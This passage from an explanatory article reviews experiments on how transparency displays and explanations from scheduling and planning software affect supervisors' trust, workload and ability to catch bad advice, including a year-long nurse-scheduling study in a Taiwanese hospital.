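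Other early experiments gave less consistent results, especially about uncertainty. Bhaskara describes one by Selkowitz and colleagues in which people monitored a robot accompanying a squad of soldiers. Showing the robot's predictions improved people's understanding of the situation and raised their trust, but these benefits were no longer clear when the display also showed uncertainty. *Effects Of Agent Transparency On Human-Autonomy Teaming Effectiveness* (Chen, Barnes and colleagues, 2017) likewise reports that showing uncertainty did not raise trust further. In a test of another vehicle-management display, reported in *Intelligent Agent Transparency* (2016), people performed better when it showed uncertainty but seemed to find it less usable.

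A planner may therefore dislike a display that helps them. More detail can also reduce trust, as it did when Kizilcec showed disappointed students the individual marks behind their grades.

van de Merwe, Mallam and Nazir (2022), in *Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance*, searched systematically for experiments in safety-critical work and found 17. *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* cites their review among several in support of the view that fuller displays can lead people to use automation more accurately. "Accurately" can hide an important difference, though, because people may get better at accepting good advice without getting better at rejecting bad advice.

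### Why people still miss bad advice

Tatasciore, Bennett and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptable Automation Transparency*, examined this difference in two experiments with 73 and 88 students. On each mission, students chose between two vehicles based on travel time, fuel use and how easily others could detect the vehicle. Software recommended one and was right 80 per cent of the time.

The simpler display showed how much each criterion counted. The fuller one also showed the software's scores for each vehicle and the conditions it had taken into account. Students could catch mistakes by comparing the chart with the map. When the software overlooked rain on a vehicle's route, for example, the rain symbol appeared on the map but not on the chart.

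In the first experiment, the fuller display raised students' acceptance of good advice from 88 to 92 per cent. It didn't significantly change their rejection of bad advice or their sensitivity. Bias moved from −0.30 to −0.48, which means students were more inclined to agree with the software. In the second experiment, students again accepted more good advice with the fuller display and made correct decisions faster, but they were no better at rejecting bad advice.

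Tatasciore and colleagues then combined these experiments with four earlier ones that used much the same task. On average, the fuller display:

- increased correct acceptance and overall sensitivity
- did not improve correct rejection
- made people more inclined to agree with the advice
- reduced decision time and workload
- increased trust

These displays are useful if the main problem is that supervisors reject good plans, but much less useful as a safeguard against bad ones. The students were new to the task and still improving during the experiments, so experienced supervisors might use the displays differently.

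It is unclear why correct rejection improved so much in Mercado and colleagues' experiment but not in these. One possible reason is that Mercado and colleagues' display listed specific uncertainties in the software's advice, which showed people where to look for problems. Tatasciore and colleagues' display presented the software's calculation, including any mistakes, and left people to find them. Bad advice was also more common in Mercado and colleagues' experiment, which may have made people more watchful.

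Telling people how confident the software is seems to help less than telling them what specifically it is unsure about. The experiment in *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* also tested labels showing whether the software was "somewhat" or "highly" confident, and these did not make people more accurate. A supervisor who reads "somewhat confident" still doesn't know whether to check the weather, the fuel or the map.

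Tatasciore and colleagues hoped people would study the fuller display more carefully if they had to ask for it. When students could choose, they asked for it on 39 per cent of missions in the first experiment and 43 per cent in the second, but their decisions were no better than when the researchers chose for them. In the first experiment, they asked for it more often on missions they thought were difficult. They did not ask for it significantly more often on missions where a wrong choice would cost them more money. A supervisor who wrongly thinks a decision is easy may therefore never open the explanation that would reveal the mistake.

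### Explanations that reassure without informing

An explanation can persuade people even when it gives no real reason. Psychologists call such explanations "placebic", after placebo pills. "Drone B is going to site 1 because this is the most suitable assignment" sounds like a reason, but gives the supervisor nothing to check. The nursing study's researchers think their explanations may have worked this way, although they didn't compare them with empty ones. They also cite research suggesting that explanations can make an unfair system seem fairer than it is.

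Empty explanations don't always work. A bare apology failed in Zehtabi and colleagues' experiment, but the students who received it already had a reason to object. A supervisor with a mild doubt and 20 other plans to approve may be easier to reassure.

An experimenter could test whether the content of explanations matters by giving some people real explanations and others empty ones of the same length. If both groups accept the same number of bad plans, the content isn't helping people catch mistakes. If trust rises equally in both groups, the explanations are raising it without giving people a better reason to trust the scheduler.

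One proposed remedy is a "cognitive forcing" design, which makes people think before they accept advice. For example, the software could ask the supervisor which drone should go to site 1 before showing its own plan. This would also let researchers see what the advice changed:

| Supervisor's first choice | Scheduler's plan | Good use of the advice |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Right | Switch to the scheduler's plan |
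| Right | Wrong | Keep the first choice |

The share of correct final decisions in the first row shows how often the advice corrects the supervisor's mistakes, and the share in the second shows how often the supervisor resists the scheduler's mistakes. An explanation that persuades people whether or not the advice is right will raise the first share and lower the second.

Neither the nursing study nor Tatasciore and colleagues' experiments tested this design. Tatasciore and colleagues' first experiment came closest, with a six-second preview in which students saw the map and the weight of each criterion before receiving any advice. They then rated the mission's difficulty, but they couldn't yet choose a vehicle because the scores were hidden. The fuller display didn't improve sensitivity in that experiment, and the researchers suggest that the preview may have reduced the display's benefit.

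Judging first takes time and may make some people defend their first answer. A roster planner could do it for a few difficult shifts each month, but a drone supervisor would seldom have time.

### When an explanation should reduce acceptance

If 80 of 100 plans are good and a supervisor accepts 95, at least 15 of the accepted plans are bad. A useful explanation should reduce that number. The nursing study therefore recommends that designers aim for calibrated trust rather than maximum trust, and that software show its limitations and past accuracy.

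Bhaskara describes an experiment by Wright and colleagues in which choosing the display that produced the most trust would have led to worse decisions. Participants guided a convoy while software recommended route changes. When the software showed a reason, such as dense fog ahead, people accepted fewer bad recommendations than when it showed none. When it also showed how old the report was, they accepted more bad recommendations than with the reason alone. Trust was highest when the software showed both the reason and the report's age, and lowest when it showed only the reason, though the differences in trust were small.

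However, lower acceptance doesn't show that an explanation is good. In the MAHALO experiment, some controllers accepted less of the optimised advice when they could see its target, because they disagreed with it about how far apart to keep aircraft. None of the advice was unsafe, so the experiment didn't test whether they could catch unsafe advice.

### Six months of use in a hospital

Most of these experiments, and the trial of a schedule-repair tool at Terranova, lasted no more than a few hours. *Explainable AI for Equitable Nurse Scheduling* (Shia, Peng and colleagues, 2026) reports a year-long study of 156 nurses at a hospital in Taiwan. Managers drew up rosters by hand from January to June 2023. From July to December, they used a scheduler that also gave nurses explanations.

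| | Rosters made by hand | Scheduler with explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Hours spent on scheduling per month | 32 | 6 |
| Errors in schedules | 18.3% | 4.8% |
| Nurses' shift preferences met | 72.4% | 88.1% |
| Nurses' satisfaction, from 1 to 5 | 3.2 | 4.4 |
| Trust in AI recommendations, from 1 to 5 | 2.8 | 4.1 |

The nurses got the scheduler and the explanations at the same time, and the study had no comparison group. They may have trusted the software more because it gave them the shifts they wanted, whatever they thought of its explanations. The hospital also gave every nurse an hour of training and set up a committee to check the rosters for unfairness, which may also have increased their trust.

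About 53 per cent of the nurses regularly looked at the explanations, and those who looked more often tended to be more satisfied (a correlation of 0.46). Shia and colleagues acknowledge that satisfaction may have made nurses more willing to look. They didn't test whether nurses understood the explanations.

The explanations covered only part of the decision. They used SHAP (Shapley Additive Explanations) to estimate how much each input, such as recent overtime, raised or lowered the amount of work a nurse was predicted to be able to take on. A separate optimiser then assigned the shifts, taking account of staffing rules, preferences and everyone else's workload. A nurse who asked "Why am I working on Saturday and not Rose?" could learn how the software had assessed their own capacity, but not how that capacity compared with Rose's, because the hospital kept colleagues' data private.

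The explanations may still have been useful in disputes. In interviews, managers said nurses complained less about unfair schedules, and one described showing the explanation to a nurse who had questioned a shift. But 11 of the 24 nurses interviewed said they were still frustrated when the scheduler overrode their preferences for fairness. Fewer complaints could mean that the schedules were fairer, or that nurses found them harder to argue with.

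Shia and colleagues report that the rosters became fairer, with new nurses' share of night shifts falling from 42 to 27 per cent, close to their share of the workforce. However, some of the published counts look odd because new nurses are listed with exactly 69 shifts in each of four categories (night, weekend, overtime and consecutive night) before the change, and exactly 49 in each afterwards. The paper doesn't explain this coincidence, so the fairness results need checking against the original records.

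Perseverance's planners have used Crosscheck for much longer, but also without a comparison group. A hospital could create one by giving every ward the same scheduler and switching the explanations on in different wards at randomly chosen times. It could also put a few deliberate errors into draft rosters to see whether managers caught more of them with the explanations, and correct any they missed before anyone worked the shifts.
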